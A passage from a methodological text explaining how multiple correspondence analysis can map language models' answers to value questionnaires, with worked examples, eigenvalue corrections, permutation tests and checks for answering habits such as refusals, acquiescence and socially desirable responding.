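Greenacre and Pardo, in *Multiple Correspondence Analysis of Subsets of Response Categories*, describe MCA as a principal component analysis with weights, which they call masses. A model's mass, r, is 1/n unless the researcher chooses unequal weights. A category's mass is f/Q. Their survey asked 3,291 Germans about 11 statements, and 2,675 people agreed with a particular one, so f is 0.813 and the mass of that response is 0.813/11, or 0.074.

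The next step is centring, which subtracts from each entry z of the indicator matrix the share f of its column. The centre of the map then represents the average model. Without this step the decomposition would start with a useless extra axis on which every point has the same position. Each centred entry is then rescaled by the masses:

s = (z − f) × √(r/(Qf))

In the example, every 1 becomes +0.144 and every 0 becomes −0.144. The squares of the 48 entries add up to 1, which is the total variance of the map. For any table with one answer per question, the total variance is J/Q − 1, the average number of categories per question minus one.

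The singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, breaks the rescaled table into a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern consists of one number u for every model, one number v for every category, and a strength. The pattern's value in a cell is the product of the model's u, the category's v, and the strength. The first pattern is the best single-pattern approximation to the table, the second is the best approximation to what is left, and so on. Each pattern is one axis, and the square of its strength is the axis's eigenvalue, λ, which equals the variance of the models' positions along that axis.

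When all the questions are yes-or-no, the eigenvalues are simply those of the ordinary correlation matrix divided by Q. Here the correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for A + B, 1 for C alone, and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A − B. Dividing by Q = 3 gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to the total variance of 1.

The numbers u and v still need rescaling to become coordinates:

model's coordinate = u × √λ/√r

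category's coordinate = v × √λ/√(f/Q)

On the first axis, v is 0.5 for a yes to A or B, −0.5 for a no to either, and 0 for both answers to C. "Yes" to A therefore lies at 0.5 × 0.707/0.408, or 0.866. For model 1, u is 0.408, and its coordinate is 0.408 × 0.707/0.354, or 0.816. The full solution is:

| Point | Axis 1 (λ = 1/2) | Axis 2 (λ = 1/3) | Axis 3 (λ = 1/6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models 1 and 2 | 0.816 | 0.577 | 0 |
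| Model 3 | 0.816 | −0.577 | 0 |
| Model 4 | 0 | −0.577 | 0.816 |
| Model 5 | 0 | −0.577 | −0.816 |
| Models 6 and 7 | −0.816 | 0.577 | 0 |
| Model 8 | −0.816 | −0.577 | 0 |
| "Yes" to A | 0.866 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" to B | 0.866 | 0 | −0.5 |
| "Yes" to C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each "no" lies opposite its "yes", at the same distance from the centre. Axis 1 separates the models that answered yes to both A and B from those that answered no to both, with the two models that gave mixed answers in the middle. Axis 2 reflects only question C. Axis 3 only separates model 4 from model 5. The signs of the axes are arbitrary, so another program may print the same map with left and right exchanged.

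Most published maps show only the first two axes. Models 4 and 5 would coincide on such a map, although they disagree on two of the three questions, because they differ only on axis 3. The squared cosine can reveal this problem. It is a model's squared coordinate on an axis divided by its squared distance from the centre, which gives the proportion of the squared distance that lies on that axis. A model's squared distance from the centre is the average of 1/f over its answers, minus 1. This equals 1 for every model here. Model 4's squared cosines on the three axes are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, so the two-dimensional map shows only a third of its squared distance from the centre, compared with all of model 1's.

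A point's contribution to an axis is the share of the axis's variance due to that point. It equals the point's mass times its squared coordinate, divided by λ. "Yes" to A has a mass of 1/6, so it contributes (1/6) × 0.75/0.5, or 25%, of the variance on axis 1. The other three answers to A and B each also contribute 25%, and the answers to C contribute nothing.

### From categories to models and back

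Two transition formulas connect the categories with the models. A model's coordinate on an axis is the average of the coordinates of the categories it chose, divided by √λ. For model 1 on axis 1, the average of 0.866, 0.866 and 0 is 0.577, and dividing by 0.707 gives 0.816. A category's coordinate is the average of the coordinates of the models that chose it, also divided by √λ. Models 1 to 4 answered yes to A. Their average on axis 1 is 0.612, and dividing by 0.707 gives 0.866 for that category.

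The same formulas apply to a data set of realistic size. One of Le Roux's respondents preferred news programmes, costume dramas, Renaissance art and French restaurants. These four categories lie at −0.881, −1.328, −1.038 and −1.270 on the first axis, and their average is −1.129. Dividing this average by the square root of the eigenvalue (0.400) gives the respondent's position, −1.129/0.633, or −1.785. This is far out on the side that Le Roux labels "matter-of-fact".

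A researcher can use the first formula to place a supplementary model from its answers alone. A supplementary model is one that was not in the original table, such as a fine-tuned version of model 4. For a fuzzy row, the researcher weights each category's coordinate by its share of the runs, sums over all categories, and divides by Q and then by √λ.

For supplementary categories, such as the developer of each model, Greenacre recommends plotting the plain average of the models in the category. Other analysts divide this average by √λ, as for active categories, which moves the point outwards. For the four models that said yes to A, the plain average is 0.612, and dividing by √λ gives 0.866. The plain average seems better for developers, because it puts a developer's point exactly in the middle of its models.

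### The Burt table

We can also find the axes from the Burt table, which counts how many models gave each pair of answers, without using the rows for individual models. The table is the transpose of the indicator matrix multiplied by the indicator matrix. It is named after the psychologist Cyril Burt. He and the psychometrician Louis Guttman arrived at identical equations but interpreted them differently, according to *Deconstructing Multiple Correspondence Analysis*.

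| | A: yes | A: no | B: yes | B: no | C: yes | C: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: yes | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A: no | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B: yes | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B: no | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C: yes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| C: no | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Correspondence analysis of this table gives the same axes, but each eigenvalue is the square of the one from the indicator matrix: 1/4, 1/9 and 1/36. The categories also move closer to the centre. Nenadić and Greenacre give the algorithm for both tables in *Computation of Multiple Correspondence Analysis, with code in R*. The Burt table has no rows for models, so the models have to be added as supplementary points. The indicator matrix is therefore the more natural starting point for a study of models, but the Burt table helps to explain a problem with MCA's percentages.

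The Burt table consists of nine blocks of four cells. The three blocks on the diagonal cross a question with itself, so their association is perfect by construction. The other six show how different questions are related, with each pair of questions appearing twice. If we measure the association in a block by its variance, each diagonal block has a value of 1, the two blocks that cross A with B have 0.25 each (the squared correlation), and the four blocks that cross C with another question have 0. The nine values add up to 3.5, of which the diagonal accounts for 3. So six-sevenths of the variance in the table is trivial, because it comes from crossing each question with itself.

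### Why raw percentages are too low

The raw percentage of an axis is its eigenvalue divided by the total variance. Axis 1 in the example has 50%, although it is the only axis that connects different questions. Raw percentages are much lower in larger tables. Le Roux's first axis has only 6.4%, yet it has a clear interpretation.

Part of the reason is that the total variance grows with the number of possible answers per question, while an eigenvalue cannot exceed 1. If every question has five possible answers, the total is 5 − 1 = 4, so no axis can have more than 25% of it, even if all the questions divide the models in the same way. With ten answers per question, the maximum is 11%. Cazes showed that dividing the answers more finely pushes every raw percentage towards zero, and therefore recommended the eigenvalues of the Burt table.

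The threshold is 1/Q because only the part of an eigenvalue above 1/Q can come from relations between different questions. An axis assigns a number to each answer, which turns each of the Q questions into a numerical variable. Greenacre shows that the axis's eigenvalue is the average of the Q × Q variances and covariances of these variables. The Q variances always add up to Q, so they contribute Q/Q², or 1/Q, to that average.

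In the example, axis 1 is above this threshold, axis 2 is exactly on it, and axis 3 is below it. On axis 1, A and B have a variance of 1.5 each and a covariance of 0.75, while C has a variance of zero. The nine numbers add up to 4.5, so their average, the eigenvalue, is 1/2. Axis 2 involves only C, so it has no covariance and its eigenvalue is exactly 1/3. On axis 3, the values for A and B run in opposite directions, so their covariance is negative and the eigenvalue falls to 1/6. An axis above the threshold therefore has to link at least two questions, though the second may be only a rewording of the first.

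The value 1/Q is also the average eigenvalue when there are enough models, because the table then has J − Q axes and their eigenvalues add up to J/Q − 1. Le Roux uses this average to decide which axes to consider. In the British survey, the average is 0.25, and 12 of the 25 axes have larger eigenvalues.

### Two corrections

Benzécri proposed a correction in 1979 that keeps only the eigenvalues above 1/Q and replaces each of them with

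[Q/(Q − 1) × (λ − 1/Q)]²

The expression inside the square brackets is the average covariance between different questions. Squaring it puts it on the scale of the Burt table. For axis 1 the calculation is (3/2 × 1/6)² = 0.25² = 0.0625. Axis 2 gets zero because its eigenvalue equals the threshold, and axis 3 is dropped. Benzécri then expressed each corrected eigenvalue as a percentage of their sum. Axis 1 gets 100% because it is the only one left.

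Greenacre keeps the corrected eigenvalues but divides them by a different total, the average variance of the blocks off the diagonal of the Burt table:

Q/(Q − 1) × [sum of λ² − (J − Q)/Q²]

The sum of λ² includes all the axes, even those below the threshold. Here it is 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/36, or 0.389. Subtracting the second term, 3/9, leaves 0.0556, and multiplying by 1.5 gives a total of 0.0833. The Burt table gives the same value, since its three pairs of questions have variances of 0.25, 0 and 0, which average 0.0833. Axis 1 therefore accounts for 0.0625/0.0833, or 75%, of this total.

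| Axis | Eigenvalue | Raw | Burt table | Greenacre | Benzécri |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% | 64% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 33% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.167 | 17% | 7% | – | – |

Neither corrected figure is exactly right. Benzécri's percentages always add up to 100% over the axes above the threshold, so a single remaining axis would get 100% however badly it reproduced the data. Greenacre calls this "overly optimistic". Le Roux, who uses Benzécri's percentages under the name "modified rates", warns that they are not rates of variance. Greenacre's percentages err on the low side. They are a lower bound on what joint correspondence analysis, a related method that fits only the blocks off the diagonal, can achieve with the same number of dimensions. In the example, a single dimension can reproduce these blocks perfectly, so joint correspondence analysis would get 100%.

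The differences are just as large with real data. Greenacre analysed the answers of 871 West Germans to four statements about science, each with five possible answers. The first two axes account for 22% of the variance of the indicator matrix and 35% of the variance of the Burt table. Greenacre's correction gives 79%, joint correspondence analysis gives 86%, and Benzécri's correction, calculated from the published eigenvalues, gives 89%. All five figures describe nearly the same map, so if one published map is said to explain 22% of the variance and another 89%, the difference may come from the formulas used.

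It seems best to publish the eigenvalues with Greenacre's percentages, and to say which formula the percentages come from. Abdi and Valentin (2007) also prefer Greenacre's version in *Multiple Correspondence Analysis*. A reader can calculate the other versions from Q, J and the eigenvalues.

These formulas assume that each model gives exactly one answer per question. In a fuzzy-coded table, the diagonal blocks have less variance, because a model that divides its runs between "yes" and "no" is less extreme than one that always answers "yes". An axis that describes only one question then has an eigenvalue below 1/Q, so subtracting 1/Q removes too much. The average for the off-diagonal blocks still makes sense if calculated directly from the blocks, but the usual shortcut no longer works.

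### When there are fewer models than categories

The number of axes is at most J − Q or n − 1, whichever is smaller. The first limit comes from the categories, because the last column of each question follows from the others. In the lecture slides *Multiple categorical variables*, which analyse 11 questions with six categories each, this limit is 66 − 11 = 55. The second limit comes from the number of models, because n points can span no more than n − 1 dimensions. Eight points, for instance, span at most seven. In the worked example, the smaller limit is J − Q = 3.

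Surveys of people usually have thousands of respondents and a few dozen categories, so the limit of n − 1 axes rarely matters. A table of language models can easily have more categories than models. Suppose 40 models answer 60 questions with four categories each. The categories would allow 240 − 60 = 180 axes, but having only 40 models limits the number to 39.

Abdi and Valentin give an example of such a table, in which three experts described six wines using ten variables with 22 categories in total. The number of categories allows at most 12 axes and the number of wines at most five, but only four axes have a positive eigenvalue because some variables repeat others. Seven of the ten variables divide the wines into the same two groups of three, and two more are identical to each other. That leaves three distinct variables, two with two categories and one with three, which together allow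 four axes.

With only 40 models, the 39 axes still reproduce every distance between the models exactly, but the threshold of 1/Q becomes far too low. The table with 60 questions has a total variance of 3, so the average eigenvalue over 39 axes is 0.077, while 1/Q is only 0.017. If the answers were random and about equally popular, the eigenvalues would range from about 0.02 to 0.16, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard approximation for large random matrices. All or nearly all of the 39 axes would then pass the threshold, even though they would reflect only noise.

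The two corrections do not solve this. In a table of 40 models, unrelated questions are somewhat correlated by chance, and both formulas count these correlations as structure. The shuffling test from the previous section is a better guide, because the shuffled tables have just as few models as the real one. It also works for fuzzy coding if the shuffling keeps each model's shares for a question together.

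Category positions are also less certain with few models. A category that four models chose gets its position from the average of their four points, so replacing one model may move it a long way. Adding questions doesn't help, because it doesn't change how many models chose each category.

### Software

For R, a free statistics program, Nenadić and Greenacre wrote the package ca, whose function mjca performs MCA and joint correspondence analysis and reports Greenacre's percentages by default. FactoMineR, another R package, reports raw percentages. GDAtools follows the approach of Le Roux and Rouanet and can leave out rare or uninteresting categories when computing the axes. In Python, the package prince includes MCA. Among commercial programs, JMP documents both Benzécri's and Greenacre's corrections. Nenadić and Greenacre's paper gives steps for programming the analysis directly, but it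 prints the condition for the correction the wrong way round, as λ ≤ 1/Q, although its numbers are correct.

Functions for MCA normally require one answer per question and cannot take a table of shares. For fuzzy-coded data, the researcher can pass the finished table to a function for simple correspondence analysis, such as `ca` in the package of the same name, which performs the same centring, rescaling and decomposition. This also makes it easy to weight models unequally, because doubling every entry in a model's row doubles its mass without changing the proportions between its answers.

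## Reading the axes: values, refusals and answering habits

MCA software returns eigenvalues, coordinates and contributions but doesn't label the axes, so the researcher has to work out what each one describes. An axis doesn't necessarily describe a value, because models can also differ in how often they refuse, agree or choose the ends of a scale.

### From contributions to a name

Looking at individual models last is safest, because someone who starts by noticing a gap between two famous models will be tempted to explain it. Le Roux begins with the eigenvalues to decide how many axes to interpret. In the British survey of tastes, the eigenvalues fall by 12% from axis 1 to axis 2, then by 7% and 5%, and by less than 4% at each later step. Le Roux interprets the first three axes.

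The next step is to find the categories that contribute more than average to the axis. The survey has 29 categories, so the average contribution is 100/29, or 3.4%. Le Roux describes axis 1 with 14 categories that together account for 89% of its variance, and all but one of them are above this average. News programmes, costume dramas and French restaurants lie on one side, and soap operas, comedies and romances on the other. Le Roux labels the two sides "matter-of-fact" and "fiction". These labels fit most of the categories, but costume dramas, which are fiction and contribute the most (12.7%), are on the matter-of-fact side. Le Roux also describes the sides as traditional and modern, which seems to fit better.

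Contributions to an axis can be added up by question. *Interpreting Axes in Multiple Correspondence Analysis* (Le Roux and Rouanet, 1998) does this for a survey of 1,049 French workers. The two questions about trade unions and the two about party politics all contribute about equally to axis 1, but the political questions account for 70% of axis 3 and the union questions for 87% of axis 4. With language models, one could add up the contributions by theme. If questions about animals contribute 70% of an axis, the axis is about animals, but if every theme contributes a little, the axis may reflect a general outlook or an answering habit.

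Le Roux and Rouanet also measure how well a contrast between two groups of answers sums up a question. If the groups have masses p and p′ and average coordinates y and y′, the contrast contributes

pp′/(p + p′) × (y − y′)²

One contrast on axis 1 is between voting for the CGT, a union close to the Communist Party, and voting for an independent union or abstaining. This contrast accounts for 68% of what the question on workplace elections contributes to the axis.

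A category can contribute a lot to an axis that represents it badly. GDAtools' *GDA tutorial* analyses the tastes of 2,000 people in music and film. Only 66 of them like musicals, yet that category contributes 14% of axis 2. Its squared cosine on that axis is 0.19, so most of its squared distance from the centre lies on other axes. Categories near it on the map may therefore not be near it in the full space.

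After naming the opposition, the researcher can look at how much each model contributes to the axis. With 40 models, the average contribution is 2.5%. If one model contributes 30%, the axis largely reflects that model, and it makes sense to repeat the analysis with it as a supplementary point. Otherwise, a good way to check the name is to read the answers of a few models at each end.

### Testing an axis against chance

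The shuffling test from the earlier sections is a permutation test, and it can give each axis a p-value. After 9,999 shuffles there are 10,000 tables, counting the real one. The p-value of axis 1 is the share of these tables whose first eigenvalue is at least as large as the real table's.

Greenacre and Primicerio (2013), in *Inference in Multivariate Analysis*, apply the test to a principal component analysis of climate data. They keep the first two axes, which have p-values of 0.0001 and 0.0013, and drop the third, which has a p-value of 0.079. For correspondence analysis they recommend comparing percentages of variance, because shuffling can change the total variance. In an MCA with equally weighted models, shuffling leaves the total unchanged, so comparing percentages or raw variances gives the same result.

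The eight-model example fails the test badly. A shuffled table has a first eigenvalue of at least 1/2 whenever two of the three questions have a correlation of 0.5 or more in either direction. This happens in 87% of all possible shuffles, so the link between A and B could easily be due to chance.

A strong first axis makes the permutation test too strict for later axes, because it leaves them less variance than they have in the shuffled tables. A variant of the test shuffles only one question to check whether it contributes to the result. In simulations by Linting, van Os and Meulman in *Permutation Tests in Linear PCA*, shuffling one variable at a time and correcting for the number of tests worked best.

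An axis can pass the test without describing a value. If some models tend to choose the first option, their answers to different questions are linked, and shuffling destroys that link just as it would destroy a link between values.

### Developers, countries and release dates

Supplementary variables describe the models without influencing the axes. Release date and the logarithm of model size are numbers, so the researcher can correlate them with the models' coordinates. For the categorical variables (developer, country and whether the weights are public), the usual measure is the correlation ratio, eta-squared. This is the variance between groups divided by the total variance on the axis.

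Suppose that developer X made models 1 to 4 in the example and developer Y made models 5 to 8. On axis 1, X's models average 0.612 and Y's average −0.612. The variance between developers is the average of the squared group means, 0.375. The variance within each developer is 0.125, and the two parts add up to the eigenvalue, 0.5. Eta-squared is 0.375/0.5, or 75%. On axis 2, both developers' models average zero, so eta-squared is zero, although each developer's models differ along that axis. When developers have different numbers of models, the squared means and the within-developer variances are each averaged using those numbers as weights.

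Eta-squared is misleading when there are many small groups. If n models were assigned to G developers at random, the expected eta-squared would be (G − 1)/(n − 1). For the 26 models from 14 developers that Sakhawat and colleagues tested, this is 13/25, or 52%, so a value of 50% would be no evidence that developers matter. It is better to include only developers with several models and to compare the result with those obtained from shuffled labels. Country labels should be shuffled among developers, not individual models, because OpenAI's eight models are not independent examples of American models.

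A typicality test asks whether a group's average could be that of a random subset of the models. For m models out of n whose average is d standard deviations from the centre, the test statistic is

d × √(m(n − 1)/(n − m))

Values beyond about ±2 are unusual. In a very small table, one can count the possibilities instead. Of the 70 ways to choose four of the eight models, four give an average at least as far from the centre as X's, so the p-value is 4/70, or 0.057.

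By convention, Le Roux considers a gap of 0.4 between two groups notable and a gap of 1.0 large. *Charting fields and spaces quantitatively* gives the same thresholds in standard deviations of the axis, so plain averages have to be divided by √λ first. In the British survey, people aged 18 to 24 and those aged 65 or over are 1.37 apart on axis 1. The lowest and highest income groups are only 0.33 apart on axis 1, but 0.67 apart on axis 2.

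The convention does not account for the number of cases, which matters more for 26 models than for 1,215 people. If Meta's four models were on average 0.4 standard deviations from the centre, the typicality statistic would be only 0.85, and even at 1.0 standard deviations it would be 2.1. For models, both the size of the gap and the test are therefore necessary.

Class-specific analysis examines how the models within one group differ from one another. It finds new axes for the group but keeps the distances calculated from all models. In the example, all four of X's models answer yes to A. B and C are uncorrelated among all eight models but have a correlation of 0.58 among these four. The first class-specific axis therefore combines B and C, and it accounts for 79% of the variance among X's models. The full map has no such axis. Robette's function in the GDAtools package calculates the angles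 between the class-specific axes and the original ones. A small angle means the group's models differ from one another in the same way as models in general. In practice, four models are too few for this analysis, but it could work for all open-weight models.

### Missing, moderate and extreme answers

*Positioning the “Middle” Category in Survey Research* (Greenacre, 2010) shows how strongly answering habits can shape a map. The survey asked 46,638 people in 32 countries eight questions about working women, each with five possible answers, and missing answers formed a sixth category. On the map, the missing answers, the moderate and middle answers, and the extreme answers form three separate groups, almost regardless of the question. This grouping is stronger than the opposition between conservative and liberal attitudes. After Greenacre excluded the missing answers, axis 1 separated extreme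 from moderate answers, and attitudes appeared only on axis 2.

Averaging may not solve the problem. When Greenacre analysed a table with countries as rows, the missing answers moved close to the centre, but the horizontal axis still separated extreme from moderate answers. A fuzzy-coded row averages a model's runs much as a country's row averages its people's answers, so a map of models could have the same axis.

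### A model that refuses everything

Suppose we add a ninth model to the example, and it refuses all three questions. Each question has a separate category for refusals, so the table now has nine columns and the total variance rises from 1 to 2. Because the new model shares no answer with the others, the first axis only separates it from them. That axis has an eigenvalue of 1, the highest possible.

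| What the axis separates | Eight models | Nine models | Nine models, refusals excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The refusing model from the rest | – | 1 | 1/9 |
| Yes to A and B from no to both | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Yes to C from no to C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Model 4 from model 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Total variance | 1 | 2 | 10/9 |

On the new axis, the ninth model lies at 2.83 and the other eight lie at −0.35. The old axes keep their eigenvalues and move down one place. The ninth model is at the exact centre of each old axis, so a reader could mistake it for a moderate. The share of total variance on the axis for A and B falls from 50% to 25%, or from 100% to 6% with Benzécri's correction. Few real models refuse everything, so the new axis's eigenvalue would usually be below 1, but a handful of models that refuse often could still produce such an axis.

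Deleting every respondent with a missing answer wastes data. It would have removed 812 of the 3,291 people in Greenacre and Pardo's German survey. They also reject deleting the columns for missing answers and running an ordinary analysis, because respondents would then have different row totals and so different masses.

Their solution is subset MCA, which Le Roux's slides present in an equivalent form called specific MCA. The researcher calculates the masses and the centre from the full table, then leaves out the refusal columns. Suppose one model gives an answer with share f and another refuses, where f′ is the share of models that refuse. The question then adds 1/f, instead of 1/f + 1/f′, to the sum used to calculate their squared distance. For example, if half of 40 models agree and four refuse, this contribution falls from 12 to 2. In the nine-model table, the refusal axis drops from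 first place to last, with an eigenvalue of 1/9. Making the refusals supplementary gives a different result because it changes the geometry of the remaining points.

However, refusals may also reveal something about values, and a second subset analysis can examine them alone. Greenacre did this with the middle answers. The first axis essentially measured how many middle answers a person gave, and the later axes showed which questions tended to get middle answers from the same people. For refusals, the later axes would be more interesting because they would show which topics the same models avoid.

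*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports an example of such selective refusal. Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about another country, and it made little difference whether that country was real or fictional. It seems reasonable to count this as a value in the sense used here, although the study's design can't show whether regulation caused it.

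Other refusals depend on the prompt. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models how they would vote in Swiss referendums. Gemini refused to answer 98% of the questions when given a brief German prompt, but only 13% when the prompt gave the full context. An axis based on the brief prompt would give little information about Gemini's values, so a refusal should persist across several prompts before anyone treats it as evidence of a model's values.

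### The arch

Ordered answers can produce an extra axis even when models differ on only one issue. Suppose a third of the models agree with every statement on an issue, a third answer "neither" and a third disagree. MCA ignores the order of the answers, so the three groups are equally far apart and form a triangle, which takes two axes to plot. In real data, models with neighbouring opinions share some answers, and the points form an arch. Axis 1 runs from agreement to disagreement, and axis 2 separates both ends from the middle.

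Statisticians also call this arch the horseshoe or Guttman effect. According to *Charting fields and spaces quantitatively*, it isn't necessarily an artefact, but it isn't especially interesting either. Researchers can merge categories or go on to the third axis. They can also use categorical principal component analysis, which can force the answers to each question into a straight line. Running MCA first is wise, because categorical principal component analysis may remove an arch before anyone notices it.

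An arch is easy to confuse with a habit of choosing extreme answers. In an arch, a model's position on axis 2 follows from its position on axis 1, with models from both ends of axis 1 on one side of axis 2 and models from the middle on the other. If models with the same position on axis 1 are far apart on axis 2, they more likely differ in their answering habits. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found such differences among eight models answering on seven-point scales. DeepSeek-V3.2's most common answer was at an endpoint more often than any other model's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's most common answers were spread evenly over the scale.

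### Agreeing with everything

Agreement bias, or acquiescence, is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In the eight-model example, models 1 and 2 answer yes to every question and model 8 answers no to every question. Suppose question A is "Tradition should guide family life" and question B is its opposite, "Tradition should not guide family life". Axis 1 would then separate models that accept both statements from models that reject both, so it would reflect agreement bias rather than an attitude to tradition.

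This makes reverse-worded pairs the obvious check. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use them to separate the trait from the bias. If F is a model's average answer to the normally worded statements, R its average answer to the reversed ones and m the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m

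On a five-point scale, a model that averages 4.2 on the normal statements (F) and 3.4 on the reversed ones (R) has a trait score of 3.4, slightly above the midpoint of 3, and a bias of 0.8. Across respondents, the share of variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between F and R. When a trait dominates, respondents who agree with the normal statements reject the reversed ones, so ρ is negative.

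Meyer and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 56 models and compared them with 20,993 people. For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variance among people and 84% among models. Across all five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variance among people and 81–90% among models. Five models gave every statement the same number, but the correlations among models stayed clearly positive without them.

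These results are a worry for any map of models based on statements that are all worded in the same direction, but they may exaggerate the problem for current models. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the ten proprietary ones had about half as much bias on average. The questionnaires also covered personality and attitudes to risk. Models may differ more on values, in which case bias would account for a smaller share of the differences. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), which had models imitate survey respondents, found a modest agreement bias in the typical language model, 0.21 of a human standard deviation. But every model distinguished between normal and reversed statements less sharply than people did.

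The direction of the bias also varies, so one cannot correct every model by subtracting the same amount. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), five models leaned towards "no" in English. Turning a choice between two options into a yes-or-no question raised the number of "no" or equivalent answers by 31% to 203%. Four of the five models leaned towards "no" even when it meant agreement. Braun used only legal texts, but *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no".

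A simple remedy is to present both versions of each statement, flip the answers to the reversed version and average the two sets of shares. A model that agrees with both versions then appears evenly split. Listing the options in both orders, as recommended earlier, cancels a preference for a place in the list but not a preference for the word "agree".

Reversed statements are not always exact opposites, however. In 30% of the paired answers in Greenacre and Pardo's survey, respondents agreed with both a statement favourable to working women and an unfavourable one. Some of this is probably agreement bias, but a person can sincerely believe that both spouses should earn money and that the household is the wife's job. It is harder to sincerely agree with both a statement and its direct negation, although a model may misread the negation.

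### Adding habits to the map

Analysts can also turn each habit into a supplementary variable and correlate it with the axes. Another check is to place an artificial respondent on the finished map as a supplementary point. This could be an imaginary model that always chooses the midpoint, which *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) used as a baseline for its alignment scores.

| Habit | Measure for each model | Artificial respondent |
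|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Share of refusals | Refuses everything |
| Agreeing | (F + R)/2 − m | Agrees with everything |
| Extreme answers | Average distance from the midpoint | Splits its runs evenly between the two ends |
| Middle answers | Share of midpoint answers | Always chooses the midpoint |

If an axis correlates strongly with one of these measures and the matching respondent lies far out on it, the axis probably reflects the answering habit. This test works for agreement only if the statements are balanced. If agreement always means support for tradition, the respondent that agrees with everything will also lie at the traditional end of a genuine value axis.

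### Socially desirable answers

Reversed statements do not reveal social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. A model biased toward kind-sounding answers will agree that it helps others and disagree that it ignores them, so its answers look consistent. This matters because Plisiecki and colleagues found socially desirable answers at one end of their dominant dimension.

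Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, measured the tendency to give socially desirable answers. They gave nine models, each with the same 50 personas, a personality questionnaire twice, once telling them to answer honestly and once to make the best possible impression. The effect size, which is the average shift in a trait score divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, was consistently large for ordinary rating scales. They then grouped the statements into 30 pairs, each with two almost equally desirable statements, and asked which of the two was more accurate. This greatly reduced the effect while largely preserving the differences between personas.

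The researcher could add the runs with the second instruction to a value space as supplementary points. If nearly all models move the same way along an axis, that axis at least partly reflects desirability. A model that hardly moves may be resistant to the instruction, or it may already have been giving the most desirable answers. The researcher could also ask people to rate how desirable each answer is and correlate the ratings with the categories' coordinates.

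The axis could still reflect values even if the correlation were strong. Developers train models towards answers that they and their users consider good, so a model may give a desirable answer in every context, including ones where nobody seems to be judging it. By the definition used here, that regularity is a value. Pairs of equally desirable answers are still useful because they show whether models differ in anything besides how closely they keep to desirable answers.

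## Testing whether the map depends on the questions chosen

An axis can pass the shuffling test, show no sign of an answering habit and still come first only because the questionnaire has more questions on its subject than on others. Suppose we add an exact paraphrase of C to the eight-model example as a fourth question, and every model answers it as it answered C. The correlation matrix now has eigenvalues of 2 for C and its paraphrase together, 1.5 for A + B, 0.5 for A − B and 0 for the difference between the two versions of C. Dividing by Q = 4 gives 0.5, 0.375, 0.125 and 0, so the C axis moves into first place.

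| Axis | Eigenvalue, three questions | Greenacre's percentage | Eigenvalue, four questions | Greenacre's percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0.500 | 75% | 0.375 | 13.3% |
| C | 0.333 | 0% | 0.500 | 53.3% |
| A against B | 0.167 | – | 0.125 | – |

The 13.3% comes from the same formulas as before. The corrected eigenvalue of the A-B axis is (4/3 × 0.125)², or 0.028. The squared correlations for the six pairs of questions are 0.25 for A with B, 1 for C with its paraphrase and 0 for the rest. Their average is 0.208, and 0.028/0.208 is 13.3%. Adding the paraphrase of C would lead a researcher to report that the models differ mainly on C, rather than on whatever A and B have in common, though no model's answers have changed. Model 1's squared distance to model 6 also falls from 2.67 to 2, while its squared distance to model 3 rises from 1.33 to 2.

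In *Linkage Index of Variables and Its Relationship with Variance of Eigenvalues*, Durand and Le Roux prove a theorem that explains the jump. For yes-or-no questions, their linkage index is a question's average squared correlation with the other questions. Questions with an above-average index contribute most to the first and last axes, and those with a below-average index contribute most to the axes in between. The paraphrase raises C's index from 0 to 0.33, while those of A and B fall from 0.125 to 0.083. In their analysis of the hair, eyes, head shape and stature of 100 men from Liverpool, stature has nearly twice the average index and contributes 34% of axis 1, while head shape has about a quarter of the average and contributes 1%.

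They suggest that an analyst who wants fewer questions can discard weakly linked ones, because the first axes then account for a larger percentage and keep their interpretation. This seems risky for a value map. It would have removed C from the original example and A or B from the enlarged one, while keeping both copies of C.

Exact paraphrases are rare, but a theme with many questions has a similar effect. If m yes-or-no questions on a theme all have a correlation of ρ with one another and none with the other questions, their common axis has an eigenvalue of (1 + (m − 1)ρ)/Q. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.3 give 3.7/Q and four with a correlation of 0.6 give 2.8/Q, so the larger theme comes first even though its questions are more weakly correlated.

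### Measuring how far two maps agree

A researcher can test how much the questions matter by repeating the MCA on the same models with different questions and comparing the two maps. Comparing them by eye is unreliable because the axes can change order and their signs are arbitrary. Researchers commonly use three measures, each of which can miss something important.

The congruence coefficient compares one axis with another. If x and y are a model's coordinates on the two axes, then, as Abdi (2022), in *Congruence*, defines it,

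φ = sum of xy / √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

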